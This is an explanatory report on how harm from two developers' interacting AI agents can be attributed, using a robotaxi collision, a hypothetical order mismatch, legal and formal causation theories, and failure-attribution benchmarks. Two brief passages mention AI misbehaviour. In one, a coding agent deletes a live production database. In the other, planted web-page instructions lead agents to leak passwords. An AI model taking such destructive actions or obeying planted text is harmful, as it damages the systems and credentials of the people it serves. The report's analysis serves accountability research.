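# Attributing joint failures between AI agents from different developers

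## What has to be attributed when two developers' agents fail together

An AI agent is a software system that plans, acts and observes the results in a loop, with limited human direction. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, set prices and bargain with suppliers, and the agent on the other side of a deal may come from a different company. Sometimes two such agents together cause harm that neither would have caused alone. Attribution means tracing a harmful outcome back to the agents whose behaviour produced it, and to the people or firms responsible for those agents. With one agent this is mostly a matter of record keeping, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues observe in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a report for the Australian government. When the agents come from two companies, attribution also involves a dispute, because each company can truthfully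 say that the other's product contributed to the harm.

A small physical example occurred on the night of 27 December 2024, when a driverless Waymo taxi hit a Serve Robotics delivery robot at an intersection in West Hollywood. TechCrunch's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (2024) gives the fullest account, based on a video from social media and statements from both companies. The delivery robot was crossing the street. It reached the kerb, backed up a little to correct itself and was starting towards the ramp when the Waymo, turning right, hit it.

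Waymo's spokesperson said Serve's robot had paused at the kerb and then driven into the turning lane just as Waymo's taxi entered the intersection. The spokesperson said the taxi's software had correctly classed the robot as an inanimate object, and the taxi had braked hard before touching it at 4 miles per hour. Serve's spokesperson said none of its robots had collided with a robotaxi before. The person who posted the video blamed the robot for running a red light, but the footage is inconclusive. Neither machine was damaged, and the taxi had no passenger. When TechCrunch asked who would be liable if a future collision did real damage, neither company gave a concrete answer. Both said they had been in touch with each other to avoid a repeat.

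Serve also confirmed that a remote human supervisor had control of the robot at the time, which was the company's normal practice at crossings. There is no public information on how much of the robot's path came from the supervisor and how much from the software. A full attribution would have to consider the supervisor as well as the two products.

Even the description of the event differs by source. In FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot versus robot*, the delivery robot is getting across "just fine in a crosswalk" until the Waymo hits it. In Waymo's version, the robot drives into a lane meant for cars. Both can be true, since the crosswalk runs across the turning lane, but readers will blame the taxi after the first account and the robot after the second. The AI Incident Database's *Waymo Robotaxi Allegedly Collides With Serve Robotics Delivery Bot in Los Angeles* lists both companies' driving systems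 as implicated and Serve as the harmed party, which is a sensible way to file the incident but does not attribute the failure.

### What counts as a joint failure

The developer of an agent is the firm that builds it, and the deployer is the firm that uses it. Waymo and Serve each fill both roles for their own machines. In ordinary commerce, different firms often fill the two roles. For example, a wholesaler that wants a sales agent will usually buy one from a specialist. A handoff is the point where one agent passes a task, a message or a commitment to another. The collision involved no handoff, because the two machines were only using the same piece of road.

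A joint failure is a harmful outcome that depended on the behaviour of two or more agents together. One rough test is whether the harm would have been avoided if each agent in turn had been replaced with another competent one. The collision passes this test because there would have been no contact if the robot had waited at the kerb, or if the taxi had stopped sooner. The agents need not be blameless, and one may have behaved much worse than the other.

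Many agent failures are not joint failures. Reid and colleagues mention a Replit coding agent that deleted a live production database. The fault lay in that one agent, so a different counterpart would have made no difference. Attacks are also a separate category. If someone plants hidden instructions in a web page so that agents reading it will leak passwords, the harm may well pass through several companies' agents, but it was intended, and the investigation is a search for whoever intended it. The two categories can overlap, since an attacker can also exploit an unintended mismatch between two agents.

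Failures among agents that one firm controls can be as technically complex as failures between different firms' agents. But the firm holds all the records, can rewrite any of the agents, and bears the loss whichever agent is at fault. It has every reason to find the true answer and no opponent to argue with. When the agents belong to different firms, each firm holds only its own part of the record and has a financial stake in the conclusion.

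### Four questions

The question "Who was responsible?" combines at least four others: what caused the harm, who is to blame for it, who pays for it, and who can prevent a repeat.

Another hypothetical case from Reid and colleagues shows how much the answers can differ. A company authorizes a procurement agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware in an online marketplace. During several days of negotiations with a seller's agent, a manager notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it in the company's permissions system. But the agent had checked its authority only once, at the start, and it closes the deal above the new limit.

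The cause, in the engineering sense, is the agent's failure to check the limit again before committing. Blame is harder to assign. The manager typed the wrong figure but corrected it in time, so more of the blame may belong to whoever set up the permissions so that a lowered limit never reached a negotiation already under way. The buying company has to pay unless the marketplace's dispute process releases it from the deal. The agent's developer could help prevent a repeat by adding a second check. The marketplace operator could do more, since a cooling-off period would protect every buyer on the platform, including those whose agents have the same flaw. Yet nobody would say that the operator caused this purchase or deserves blame for it.

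(By the replacement test this is closer to a fault in one agent than to a joint failure, since any honest seller's agent would have accepted the offer. The four answers come apart anyway.)

Cause, blame, payment and responsibility for prevention can fall to different parties because each is decided on different grounds. Cause depends on what would have happened otherwise, and software can be a cause as easily as a person can. Blame requires someone who could and should have acted differently. Contracts and law determine who pays, and they sometimes put a loss on a party that did nothing wrong. The party best placed to prevent future failures may have had no part in the harm. In the Waymo and Serve case, the two companies were willing to work on prevention while leaving open who would pay, which is a coherent position.

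The question of cause divides further into causal attribution, which is finding the agent whose behaviour brought about an outcome, and principal attribution, which is finding the person or firm that authorised the agent to act. An investigator can succeed at one and fail at the other. For example, an online seller might know exactly which message ruined a transaction but not whose agent sent it.

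### The "confirmed" order

An invented case will suit close analysis better than the collision, because the collision involved a human supervisor and its facts are disputed.

A buyer uses a purchasing agent developed by Firm A, and a seller of perishable goods uses a sales agent developed by Firm B. The two agents agree on a quantity and a price of $12,000, then exchange a message with the status "confirmed". Firm A designed its agent to treat "confirmed" as a hold, meaning that the seller sets the goods aside until payment arrives (reading X), while Firm B designed its agent to treat it as a binding order to be shipped at once (reading Y). The seller's agent ships the goods. Nobody on the buyer's side expects a delivery, so nobody is there to receive it, and the goods spoil.

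Both designs are reasonable. A hold protects a buyer whose finance department has yet to approve the payment, and immediate shipping suits a seller whose stock goes off in days. There are four possible combinations:

| | Seller's agent uses X (hold until payment) | Seller's agent uses Y (binding order) |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer's agent uses X (hold until payment)** | The seller holds the goods, the buyer pays, the goods ship. The deal succeeds. | The goods ship at once, nobody takes delivery, and they spoil. The deal fails. |
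| **Buyer's agent uses Y (binding order)** | The buyer waits for delivery while the seller waits for payment, and the goods spoil in storage. The deal fails. | The goods ship at once, the buyer takes delivery and pays. The deal succeeds. |

The top right cell shows what happened. The deal fails only when the readings differ, so neither reading is a defect on its own. If Firm B says that X was the mistake, Firm A can point to the top left cell, where X works. Firm B can then point to the bottom right cell, where the other reading works too.

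The table also shows why nobody caught the problem beforehand. Suppose Firm A tests its agent against simulated sellers. Its own engineers write them, so they use X, and every test lands in the top left cell. Firm B's tests all land in the bottom right. Each agent passes its own developer's tests, and running more of them would not change that. Reid and colleagues suggest that a firm with no access to its counterparties can test against plausible stand-ins, including other copies of its own agent, though they rate this below joint testing by all the firms involved. Copies would not reveal this fault, because they interpret "confirmed" the same way the original does.

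Either firm can repair the failure alone, Firm A by switching to Y or Firm B by switching to X. But if both firms learn of the spoiled shipment and each adopts the other's reading to fix the problem, the agents move to the bottom left cell and the deals fail again.

A common technical standard does not rule all this out. The best known is the Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, which Google announced in April 2025 so that agents from different vendors could find each other and hand over work. Rijo (2026) explains in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* that the protocol gives every task one of eight states, such as "working", "completed" or "rejected", and lets a message carry text, files or structured data. These states track a task's progress but do not settle whether an order binds the buyer. The requesting agent also receives results without the reasoning behind them, so Firm A's agent cannot see the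 rule that Firm B's agent is applying. Stricter message formats are of limited help. Reid and colleagues point out that a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" can mean different things in practice on either side of a handoff. They call the resulting failure silent, because each agent carries on normally under its own interpretation. They expect each side to maintain afterwards that its agent acted correctly, and in the "confirmed" case both would be right.

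Applying the four questions to this case shows the difficulty. Both readings of "confirmed" were necessary to the harm, and it is not obvious that anyone is to blame. The buyer or the seller initially bears the $12,000 loss, though neither chose what the word would mean. Firms A and B can change that meaning but have not lost anything yet. Few joint failures are simpler than this one. When dozens of agents are involved, the harm may come from a long run of individually reasonable actions, with no mismatched word to find. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation.

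### How often agents from different companies meet

Automated systems from rival companies have interacted in markets for years. Reid and colleagues cite retailers' pricing software, which reacts to competitors' live prices many times a day, and advertising auctions that clear in milliseconds. Agents that exchange messages and make commitments in ordinary language are much newer, and as of late 2026 preparations for encounters between them are well ahead of actual use.

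Organisations are making considerable preparations for agents from different developers to work together. A2A Protocol's own announcement, *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), reports that more than 150 organisations back the standard and that it is in production use in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms. Backing a protocol doesn't mean that an organisation lets its agents make deals with unfamiliar parties, however, and some of the production use stays inside a single company. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, an engineer at the data firm Eon describes using A2A to connect parts of Eon's own assistant. General adoption figures don't show how often agents deal with other companies' agents either. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a survey for the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40 percent of respondents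 from companies with revenues above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 percent a year earlier, but this covers agents of every kind.

Many firms still don't let agents make decisions. According to PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026), agents were restricted to looking things up at all the wholesale firms surveyed, 90 percent of the retailers and 85 percent of the construction firms. When agents do negotiate, the other party is often a human. Walmart uses Pactum's agents to bargain with suppliers at scale, but people still represented the suppliers when Reid and colleagues wrote in August 2026. Reid and colleagues also consulted insurers, banks, marketplaces and startups, and found that deliberately connecting several agents was rare even within one organisation.

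Agents from different developers already deal with each other, mostly in pilots. EMARKETER's *Agentic ad buying takes shape as standards and expectations emerge* describes a television advertising campaign for a skincare brand of the French company Pierre Fabre, in which buyer agents from Olyzon dealt with seller agents from Swivel. In November 2026, a deal between a Russian and an Indian agent was still novel enough to be announced at a conference. Осипов (2026) reported it in *AI Journey. ИИ-агенты впервые заключили сделку* as Russia's first cross-border deal between agents. Consumer versions are further off. *When Agents Meet*, by Salesforce researchers Venkit, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes a hypothetical near-future scene in which a personal assistant haggles with car dealers' agents.

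The less visible route is probably the more important one for attribution. Reid and colleagues note that consumers' own agents are starting to use companies' customer-service systems. The two agents interact without a prior pilot or contract, and the company may not know that its customer is a machine. An agent built for human customers, who would ask what "confirmed" meant if they were unsure, can then end up serving an agent that does not ask.

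There is little evidence of joint failures in deployment. Companies seldom publish their agents' failures, and the Incident Database holds a single news report on the Waymo and Serve collision. For failures between different firms' agents, Reid and colleagues rely largely on simulations, security demonstrations and older trading and pricing algorithms. They explain how a misread handoff happens but don't report a case of one. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind warn that accountability is hard to track in large systems of agents, but they say their proposals are meant for a future network, not today's. Nobody can yet say how often two developers' agents fail together. The low count of known cases is weak evidence that such failures are rare, because both firms would most likely record a spoiled shipment like the one above as an ordinary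 commercial dispute.

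## What it means for an agent to be a cause of a joint failure

Suppose the buyer and the seller in the "confirmed" case both complain to the firms that built their agents. Each firm has the same defence available. Firm A's version runs like this:

1. The goods would not have spoiled if Firm B's agent had behaved differently.
2. If a loss would not have happened without the behaviour of Firm B's agent, the loss is Firm B's doing.
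3. If the loss is Firm B's doing, it is not Firm A's doing.
4. Therefore the loss is not Firm A's doing.

Premise 1 is true, because the deal succeeds whenever the two readings match. But Firm B can offer the same argument with the names swapped, and premise 1 is still true for the same reason. If both arguments were sound, the loss would be nobody's doing, although premises 1 and 2 imply that it was both firms' doing. So premise 2 or premise 3 must be false.

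Which premise is false depends on what "doing" means. If it means that Firm B's agent contributed to the loss, premise 2 is true but premise 3 is false, since two agents can contribute to the same loss. If it means that Firm B's agent caused the loss alone, premise 3 is true but premise 2 is false. The argument is persuasive only when "doing" is used in both senses. Firm A has shown that Firm B's agent was a cause of the loss, but not whether its own agent was also a cause.

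### Where the but-for test fails

Premise 1 applies the but-for test, under which an act is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The computer scientist Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, calls this perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases, which are civil claims for harm. By this test, each reading of "confirmed" was a cause of the loss.

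Applying the test means deciding what would have happened instead. In *Causation*, the legal scholars Wright and Puppe (2016) imagine a driver going ten miles an hour over the limit. Without the speeding, he might have driven at the limit, driven more slowly, or been playing golf. Similarly, a seller's agent that didn't treat "confirmed" as a binding order might have held the goods, asked the buyer what the word meant, or abandoned the deal. Any of these would have prevented the spoiled shipment, so it doesn't matter here which one is assumed. In other disputes the alternatives will lead to different outcomes, and each firm will favour the alternative that clears its own agent.

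The but-for test fails when there are two causes and either would have been enough. In a variant of the example, the buyer's and seller's agents read "confirmed" the same way, and the goods travel in a refrigerated truck. Each agent has a fault that makes it tell the haulier to switch off the cooling, and the haulier obeys any such instruction. Both instructions arrive together and the goods spoil. Either instruction alone would have spoiled them, so by the but-for test neither agent is a cause. Each firm can now truthfully argue that the loss would have happened anyway, instead of arguing, as before, that it needed the other firm's agent.

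The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes a similar case, in which two huntsmen independently shoot and kill a third person at the same moment. Almost no one would excuse both huntsmen, and Wright and Puppe say that courts generally agree. They also reject a popular repair, which is to describe the harm in more detail. If the harm is "spoilage following two instructions", each instruction becomes necessary to it. But the same method would make the haulier's hat a cause if the description mentioned the hat. This repair is tempting with software agents because their logs contain so much detail, and any logged message can be added to the description.

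### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

The legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré developed a better test, which Richard Wright refined and named in 1985, as *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* recounts. NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An event is a cause of a harm if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually occurred and were together sufficient for the harm, but would not have been sufficient without the event.

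In the truck case, the buyer's agent's instruction, goods that need cooling and a haulier who obeys are together enough to spoil the goods, but they are not enough without the instruction. The seller's agent's instruction passes the same test with its own set of conditions. Both agents are therefore causes, as they should be. In the "confirmed" case, every sufficient set must contain both readings, so both are causes there too.

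Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, report that most scholars consider Wright's analysis an improvement on Hart and Honoré's. Halpern objects that nobody has defined "sufficient". In one example, a woman drinks poisoned tea, and someone shoots her dead before the poison can work. The shot killed her, yet the poison and her drinking it still seem to be a sufficient set for her death. Wright answers that the set must also include her being alive when the poison took effect, which she wasn't. Halpern replies that in the ordinary sense of "sufficient" this condition adds nothing, since she dies whether or not it holds. Wright and Puppe have a stricter sense in mind, which requires every step of the causal process to have actually occurred. This gives the right answer, but applying it requires already knowing the process in detail.

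The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a different objection, that reliable generalisations about which conditions are sufficient for which outcomes exist mainly for inorganic processes and not for human decisions. Agents built on language models raise the same problem, because they can respond differently to the same message on different days.

### Causes in a structural model

Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition that starts from an explicit model. The modeller chooses variables and writes an equation for each one that depends on others. For the truck, let *p* be 1 if the buyer's agent sends the instruction and 0 if it doesn't, and let *s* be defined the same way for the seller's agent. The goods spoil if either is 1. For the "confirmed" case, the variables are the two readings, and the deal fails if they differ. The equations give the outcome of any intervention, such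 as changing one reading and leaving the other alone.

In the version that Halpern sets out, an event is a cause of a harm in a given model if it meets three conditions:

- The event and the harm both happened.
- There is some setting of the other variables, possibly different from the actual one, under which changing the event would remove the harm. Under that setting the harm must still occur if the event stays as it was, even if variables on the path between them return to their actual values.
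- The event contains nothing superfluous. (This stops "sent the instruction and logged the time" from counting as the cause.)

Both readings of "confirmed" count as causes without any change to the other variables. In the truck case, the instruction from the buyer's agent counts as a cause once the modeller sets *s* to 0, because the spoilage then depends on *p*.

The clause about actual values deals with cases like the poisoned tea. Suppose the buyer's agent's instruction has already ruined the goods when the seller's agent's instruction reaches the haulier. The modeller adds a variable for whether the seller's agent's instruction spoiled anything, and its actual value is "no". To show that this instruction was a cause, the modeller has to remove the buyer's agent's instruction and still get spoilage with the variable held at "no", which is impossible. Only the buyer's agent is a cause.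 Halpern concludes that a model can separate a real cause from a pre-empted one only if it contains a variable that differs between them. He compares this with courtroom evidence about which side a bullet entered from. The equivalent here would be the truck's temperature record, which neither developer holds.

Every such verdict depends on the causal model used. Halpern gives the example of two defendants who discharge 15 and 13 units of effluent, when 14 are enough to do harm. If the larger polluter could only have discharged everything or nothing, the other's 13 units are not a cause. If it could also have discharged 4 units, the 13 units are a cause, because in that case the harm would have depended on them. Halpern considers it a merit that his definition moves the argument to the choice of model. This helps two developers in a dispute only modestly, since each can build a defensible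 model of its own, but they would at least know what they disagree about.

### Degrees of responsibility are not shares

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace the yes-or-no verdict on causation with a degree of responsibility. Let *k* be the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the harm depended on the agent. The agent's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), or 0 if it is not a cause. In their main example, an election, if a candidate wins 6–5, the result depends on every vote for the winner, so each of those voters has responsibility 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before the result depended on any one vote, so each voter has responsibility 1/6.

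In the "confirmed" case, the loss already depends on each agent, so *k* is 0 and each agent scores 1. The scores add up to 2, so they can't be used to divide a $12,000 loss, because the victim would collect $24,000. In the truck case, one other fact has to change, the other agent's instruction, so each agent scores 1/2. Those scores add up to 1, but only by coincidence. The winning voters' scores add up to 6 in the close election and 11/6 in the landslide.

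An agent whose instruction would have ruined the goods by itself scores 1/2, while an agent whose reading of "confirmed" was harmless on its own scores 1. A score of 1 means that correcting this agent alone would have prevented the harm, and a score of 1/2 means that someone would have had to correct another agent too. The comparison looks backwards at first, but the score makes sense as a measure of how much the outcome depends on one component, and Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to check fault tolerance in engineering. It is useful to whoever repairs the system but is little help in deciding who should pay.

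Some evidence suggests that the Chockler–Halpern measure tracks ordinary judgement. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups of people counted triangles. It reports that the measure predicted how participants assigned responsibility better than a simple but-for model or a model based on the size of each person's error. Halpern mentions later work suggesting that people also consider how many different ways someone could have been critical to the outcome. He calls the formula naive and says that a version in which the score halves with every extra change may sometimes fit better.

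### Dividing the $12,000

The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, does produce shares that add up. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, use it to assign responsibility among agents. The idea is to add the agents one at a time, record how much the loss rises with each, and average over every possible order. With two agents there are only two orders, so

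Firm A's share of the loss is the average of the loss its agent adds when firm B's agent is absent and the loss it adds when B's agent is present. The first amount is the loss with only A's agent minus the loss with neither agent. The second is the loss with both agents minus the loss with only B's agent.

"Loss with A's agent only" means the loss if A's agent behaves as it really did and some substitute takes the place of B's agent. The formula doesn't specify how the substitute behaves. Mu and Najib assume that substitutes do whatever makes the harm least likely. Another option is a substitute that follows an agreed norm about what "confirmed" means. The results are very different:

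| How a substitute behaves | Loss with A's agent only | Loss with B's agent only | Firm A's share | Firm B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does whatever prevents the loss | $0 | $0 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Uses X, the agreed norm | $0 | $12,000 | $0 | $12,000 |
| Uses Y, the agreed norm | $12,000 | $0 | $12,000 | $0 |

In every row the loss is $12,000 with both real agents and nothing with two substitutes. What the agents did is also the same in every row. Only the norm changes, and it moves the entire loss from one firm to the other. If the agreed norm were to ask whenever a status was unclear, both agents would have broken it and the split would return to $6,000 each. (The truck case also gives $6,000 each if substitutes send no instruction, so equal shares don't reveal whether the harm needed both agents or only one.)

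So dividing the loss requires a norm, which the causal facts don't provide. Halpern's refined definition makes this explicit by building norms into causation itself. The modeller ranks possible situations by how normal they are, and when testing whether something is a cause, may only use situations at least as normal as the actual one. If X is the convention, a deal in which both agents use X is more normal than what happened, so the seller's agent's use of Y counts as a cause. A deal in which both use Y breaks the convention twice, and if the modeller ranks that as less normal than breaking it once, the buyer's agent's use of X no longer counts as a cause. Halpern concedes that this gives the modeller a lot of freedom, since a suitable ranking can make any causal claim false.

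Wright and Puppe treat causation as a question of fact, free of norms, and legal responsibility as a separate question about which causes should have consequences. *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* (Wright 2021) separates ultimate liability from both. Separating causation from norms seems better for a dispute between developers, because the firms can agree that both agents were causes before they argue about conventions. But someone still has to supply a norm later, to decide which causes should have consequences.

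### Objections

An equal split needs a norm even when the facts are symmetrical, because the shares depend on the number of parties, and the causal structure doesn't determine whether a developer and its customer count as one party or two. Suppose the seller's agent misread "confirmed" only because of a setting the seller's staff had chosen, so that the loss depended on the actions of Firm A, Firm B and the seller. Each share is then $4,000, and the seller's side bears $8,000 in total instead of $6,000.

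Foreseeability can also break the tie. Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as its expected degree of responsibility, given what it believed before acting. Suppose Firm A believed that one in ten sales agents used Y, and Firm B believed that half of purchasing agents used X. Their degrees of blame are 0.1 and 0.5, so if the loss is divided in that proportion, Firm A bears $2,000 and Firm B bears $10,000. Unfortunately, this rewards a firm for not investigating other firms' agents. Chockler and Halpern say that a court may care more about what someone should have believed, as with a doctor who prescribed a risky drug without checking the patient's blood pressure. How much a developer should find out about other firms' agents again depends on norms.

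A third reply is that norms can be facts. Halpern lists statistical frequency among the things that make behaviour normal, along with moral judgements and agreed conventions, and an investigator could count how many sales agents treat "confirmed" as binding. If 95 percent did, most people would expect Firm A to have known. In a mature market, such a count might settle most disputes, but deals between different developers' agents are so new that there may be no settled practice to count. Even where there is one, it takes a further argument to show that the minority should pay for mismatches.

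In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) bases responsibility on autonomy. His Downstream Principle holds that an autonomous agent can refuse whatever another agent offers, so the receiver is responsible for what it accepts. Under this principle, if the buyer's agent sent "confirmed" and the seller's agent acted on it, Firm B is responsible. The principle would work well as a default rule, because it gives every developer a reason to check incoming messages. It is less convincing as a deduction from the causal facts. The receiver's power to refuse a message shows that it was a cause, which nobody disputed, but the sender also had the power to word the message differently. In a negotiation, each agent is also downstream of the other at some point. Burgess himself expects complicated cases to usually end in a compromise between several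 parties.

### When behaviour is a matter of chance

Mu and Najib extend the analysis from predictable agents to agents that act at random in uncertain environments. They begin with a version of NESS in which an agent bears responsibility for an outcome if its strategy, combined with the strategies of some group of other agents, guarantees the outcome, and those other strategies alone do not. An agent that makes harm more likely without guaranteeing it can fail this test, so they use the Shapley value to measure how much each agent raises the probability of harm.

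In one example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in the snow. If it brakes, car 1 has a 0.2 chance of failing to stop, and car 2 has a 0.6 chance. Neither brakes, and they crash. The chance of a crash would have been 0.2 if only car 1 had braked, 0.6 if only car 2 had, and 0.12 if both had. The formula gives car 1 a degree of 0.64 and car 2 a degree of 0.24. Car 1 gets more because its braking would have reduced the risk more. The degrees add up to 0.88, and the remaining 0.12 is assigned to neither car because no choice of theirs could have removed it. Neither the but-for test nor the Chockler–Halpern score separates out this unavoidable part.

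These unequal figures don't contradict the claim that causal facts can't divide a loss, because they depend on the norm that each car ought to have done its best to prevent a crash. A different norm can change them. If car 1 has the right of way, so that its substitute drives on while car 2's substitute brakes, the same formula gives car 1 a degree of 0 and car 2 a degree of 0.4.

Suppose that in the "confirmed" case the buyer's agent always uses X, but the seller's agent is inconsistent, using Y in 70 percent of deals and X in the rest. The expected loss is $8,400 per deal. The best possible buyer's agent would always use Y, but it would still fail to match in 30 percent of deals, for an expected loss of $3,600 per deal. Under Mu and Najib's assumption, Firm A's share is $2,400 and Firm B's is $6,000. If the seller's agent used Y in only 30 percent of deals, the buyer's agent would already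 be making the best choice available, and Firm B would bear the whole expected loss. Inconsistency can therefore break the tie without any convention about the word "confirmed", as long as everyone accepts that agents should try to prevent losses.

Mu and Najib don't claim to have given a definitive account of responsibility. They also show how to compute stable outcomes among agents that weigh their own expected responsibility against their rewards, which might one day help developers design more careful agents. Both the account and the computation require a full model of every agent's strategy, including the probabilities, but in a dispute between two firms, each firm would know at most its own agent's strategy.

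### Diffuse causation and the $23 million book

A pricing spiral on Amazon that built up over many reasonable steps is a good test of diffuse causation because its mechanism is simple enough to calculate. The biologist Michael Eisen described it in a blog post that *The Genetics of Book Price Design* (Gregory, 2011) dates to 22 April 2011.

In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen reports that a researcher in his laboratory went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book, and found two new copies priced at well over $1 million. Eisen followed the prices for more than a week and worked out the pattern. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. The product of the two multipliers is about 1.268, so each round raised both prices by roughly 27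 percent. The higher price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day, profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97.

The multipliers are well supported, since they matched the public prices to several digits day after day, but the motives are Eisen's guesses. He thinks profnath had a copy and wanted to price it slightly below the competition. His preferred explanation for bordeebook is that it had no copy, relied on its better customer ratings to attract buyers, and needed a margin to cover buying the book elsewhere if someone ordered it. Both strategies make commercial sense. These were simple pricing programs, not agents that plan, and the harm was slight, but the case has the structure of a joint failure.

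No single repricing stands out as the mistake. From the later price of $134.97, a plausible starting point, it takes about 51 rounds at 27 percent a round to reach the peak. Skipping any one of them would have left the book at about $18.7 million, which is no more sensible than $23.7 million. If a price above $1 million counts as the failure, 38 rounds would have been enough. Thirteen other rounds would have to be removed before any particular one mattered, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/14. Chockler and Halpern say that people would naturally call the cause in the 11–0 election "diffuse", and the low degrees of responsibility give that word a definite meaning. Resetting the price would not have fixed the problem for long, because the same two rules would have started the climb again. Searching the price history for a decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have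 avoided the failure, is therefore the wrong way to investigate this case.

Each seller's pricing rule is a but-for cause with a degree of responsibility of 1, like the two readings of "confirmed", even though causation is diffuse among the individual steps. If bordeebook had charged no more than 1.0017 times profnath's price, or if profnath had undercut bordeebook by at least 21.3 percent, the product of the multipliers would not have exceeded 1 and the spiral would never have begun. Some other failures described as diffuse may also turn out to have concentrated causes when someone examines the agents' designs as well as their actions. When agents' behaviour follows no simple rule, there may be no comparably simple cause to find.

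Many readers will still feel that bordeebook was more at fault, because its rule would push prices up against any rival that priced slightly below it, which is a common way to compete. Profnath's rule causes trouble only against a rival that sets its price well above profnath's. This is the argument from frequency again, and it is fairly persuasive here.

Eisen attributes the climb to neither program having a sanity check on its prices. A price ceiling in either program, or one imposed by Amazon, would have stopped it. Halpern discusses a similar problem about a patient who goes untreated in a hospital with 100 doctors. Any of them could have treated him, but only one had the job. That doctor's inaction counts as a cause because he was expected to treat the patient, and the other 99 were not. Whether Amazon's inaction was a cause of the book's $23 million price similarly depends on whether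 anyone expects a marketplace to check its sellers' prices.

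## Finding the decisive error in a complete record

Eisen could explain the $23 million book because two multipliers produced the whole price history. Agents built on language models rarely follow rules that simple, so an investigator must work from the trace, the time-ordered record of what the agents did, said and received. In the best case, one investigator holds the complete trace and nobody disputes its contents. Researchers have studied this case since 2025, mostly by using language models to read traces of failed runs and identify what caused the failure. The models are often wrong, and human experts often disagree.

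### One agent and one step

The usual definition of the task comes from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). An investigator takes a failed run in which agents act one at a time, picks a step *t* where the acting agent *i* made a mistake, and imagines a correct action in its place. The earlier steps stay the same, and the later steps adjust. The mistake is a decisive error if the correction would turn the failure (*Z* = 1) into a success (*Z* = 0). If several mistakes qualify, the investigator chooses the one with the smallest *t*.

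This is the but-for test applied to single steps, plus a convention of choosing the earliest when several qualify. One argument for the convention is that later mistakes often grow out of earlier ones, so a developer who repairs the first may not have to repair the rest. This argument works well for a firm that can rewrite every agent in the run. It is weaker between two firms, because the earliest mistake may be in an agent that only the other firm can change. *DeFA* (2026) uses a different rule. Its program compares how directly each qualifying step explains the failure. In one example, it links steps 12, 16 and 19 and selects step 16.

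Zhang, Yin and colleagues adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this makes almost every mistake decisive, because a run in which everything after step *t* goes right will usually succeed whatever happened at step *t*. The earliest decisive error would then be the earliest mistake, even a harmless one that another agent fixed two steps later. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, more sensibly let the later steps unfold as they would have after the correction. But someone then has to work out how the agents would have behaved, which the trace doesn't record.

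Other researchers look for a different step. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. In its example, an agent invents a fact, and two steps later a verifier meant to catch such errors lets it through. The paper holds the verifier responsible because the run could still have recovered until then. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looks for the earliest relevant error that nobody repaired and excludes later steps that merely pass it on, so it would pick the agent that invented the fact. If different firms built the two agents, the choice of definition decides which firm is at fault.

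The decisive error, the point after which the agent never recovers, and the first outward sign of trouble can be several steps apart. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) marked all three in 1,184 failed runs by single coding agents. Half of the runs contained their decisive error by step 7, half had passed the point of no recovery by about step 12, and half had shown an outward sign of trouble by about step 16.

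### Who said "confirmed" first

Suppose the trace of the spoiled shipment shows the buyer's agent sending "confirmed" at step 8, meaning a hold, and the seller's agent shipping the goods at step 9. The goods would have survived if either the buyer's agent had written "please hold these until we pay" or the seller's agent had held them. Both steps are therefore decisive errors, and Firm A is at fault under the earliest-step rule.

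Suppose the seller's agent sends "confirmed" at step 8 to mean that it is about to ship. The buyer's agent takes this as a hold and replies "thank you" at step 9, and the goods leave at step 10. Firm B is at fault by the same rule, although the designs and the loss are the same as before and the only difference is which agent used the word first.

The inevitability rule looks more stable only because the seller's agent happens to act last. A correct action could have saved the goods until that agent shipped them, so under this rule the decisive error is Firm B's in both versions. If the readings had been reversed, the goods would have spoiled while both agents waited, and the trace would contain no entry to identify as the decisive error.

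Under Zhang, Feng and colleagues' rule for handoffs, the instruction is the decisive step if it already contained the error and the recipient carried it out. The recipient's step is decisive only if the recipient introduced the error. Whether "confirmed" was a bad instruction or a good one that the recipient misread depends on what the word should have meant, and no norm established that. The lack of that norm also prevented a division of the $12,000.

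### The first benchmark

Zhang, Yin and colleagues also assembled a test set called Who&When, which contains 184 failed attempts to answer real-world questions. In 126 of them, an algorithm had put together a team of agents for the question, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the attempts. They were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels, and discussed those until they agreed.

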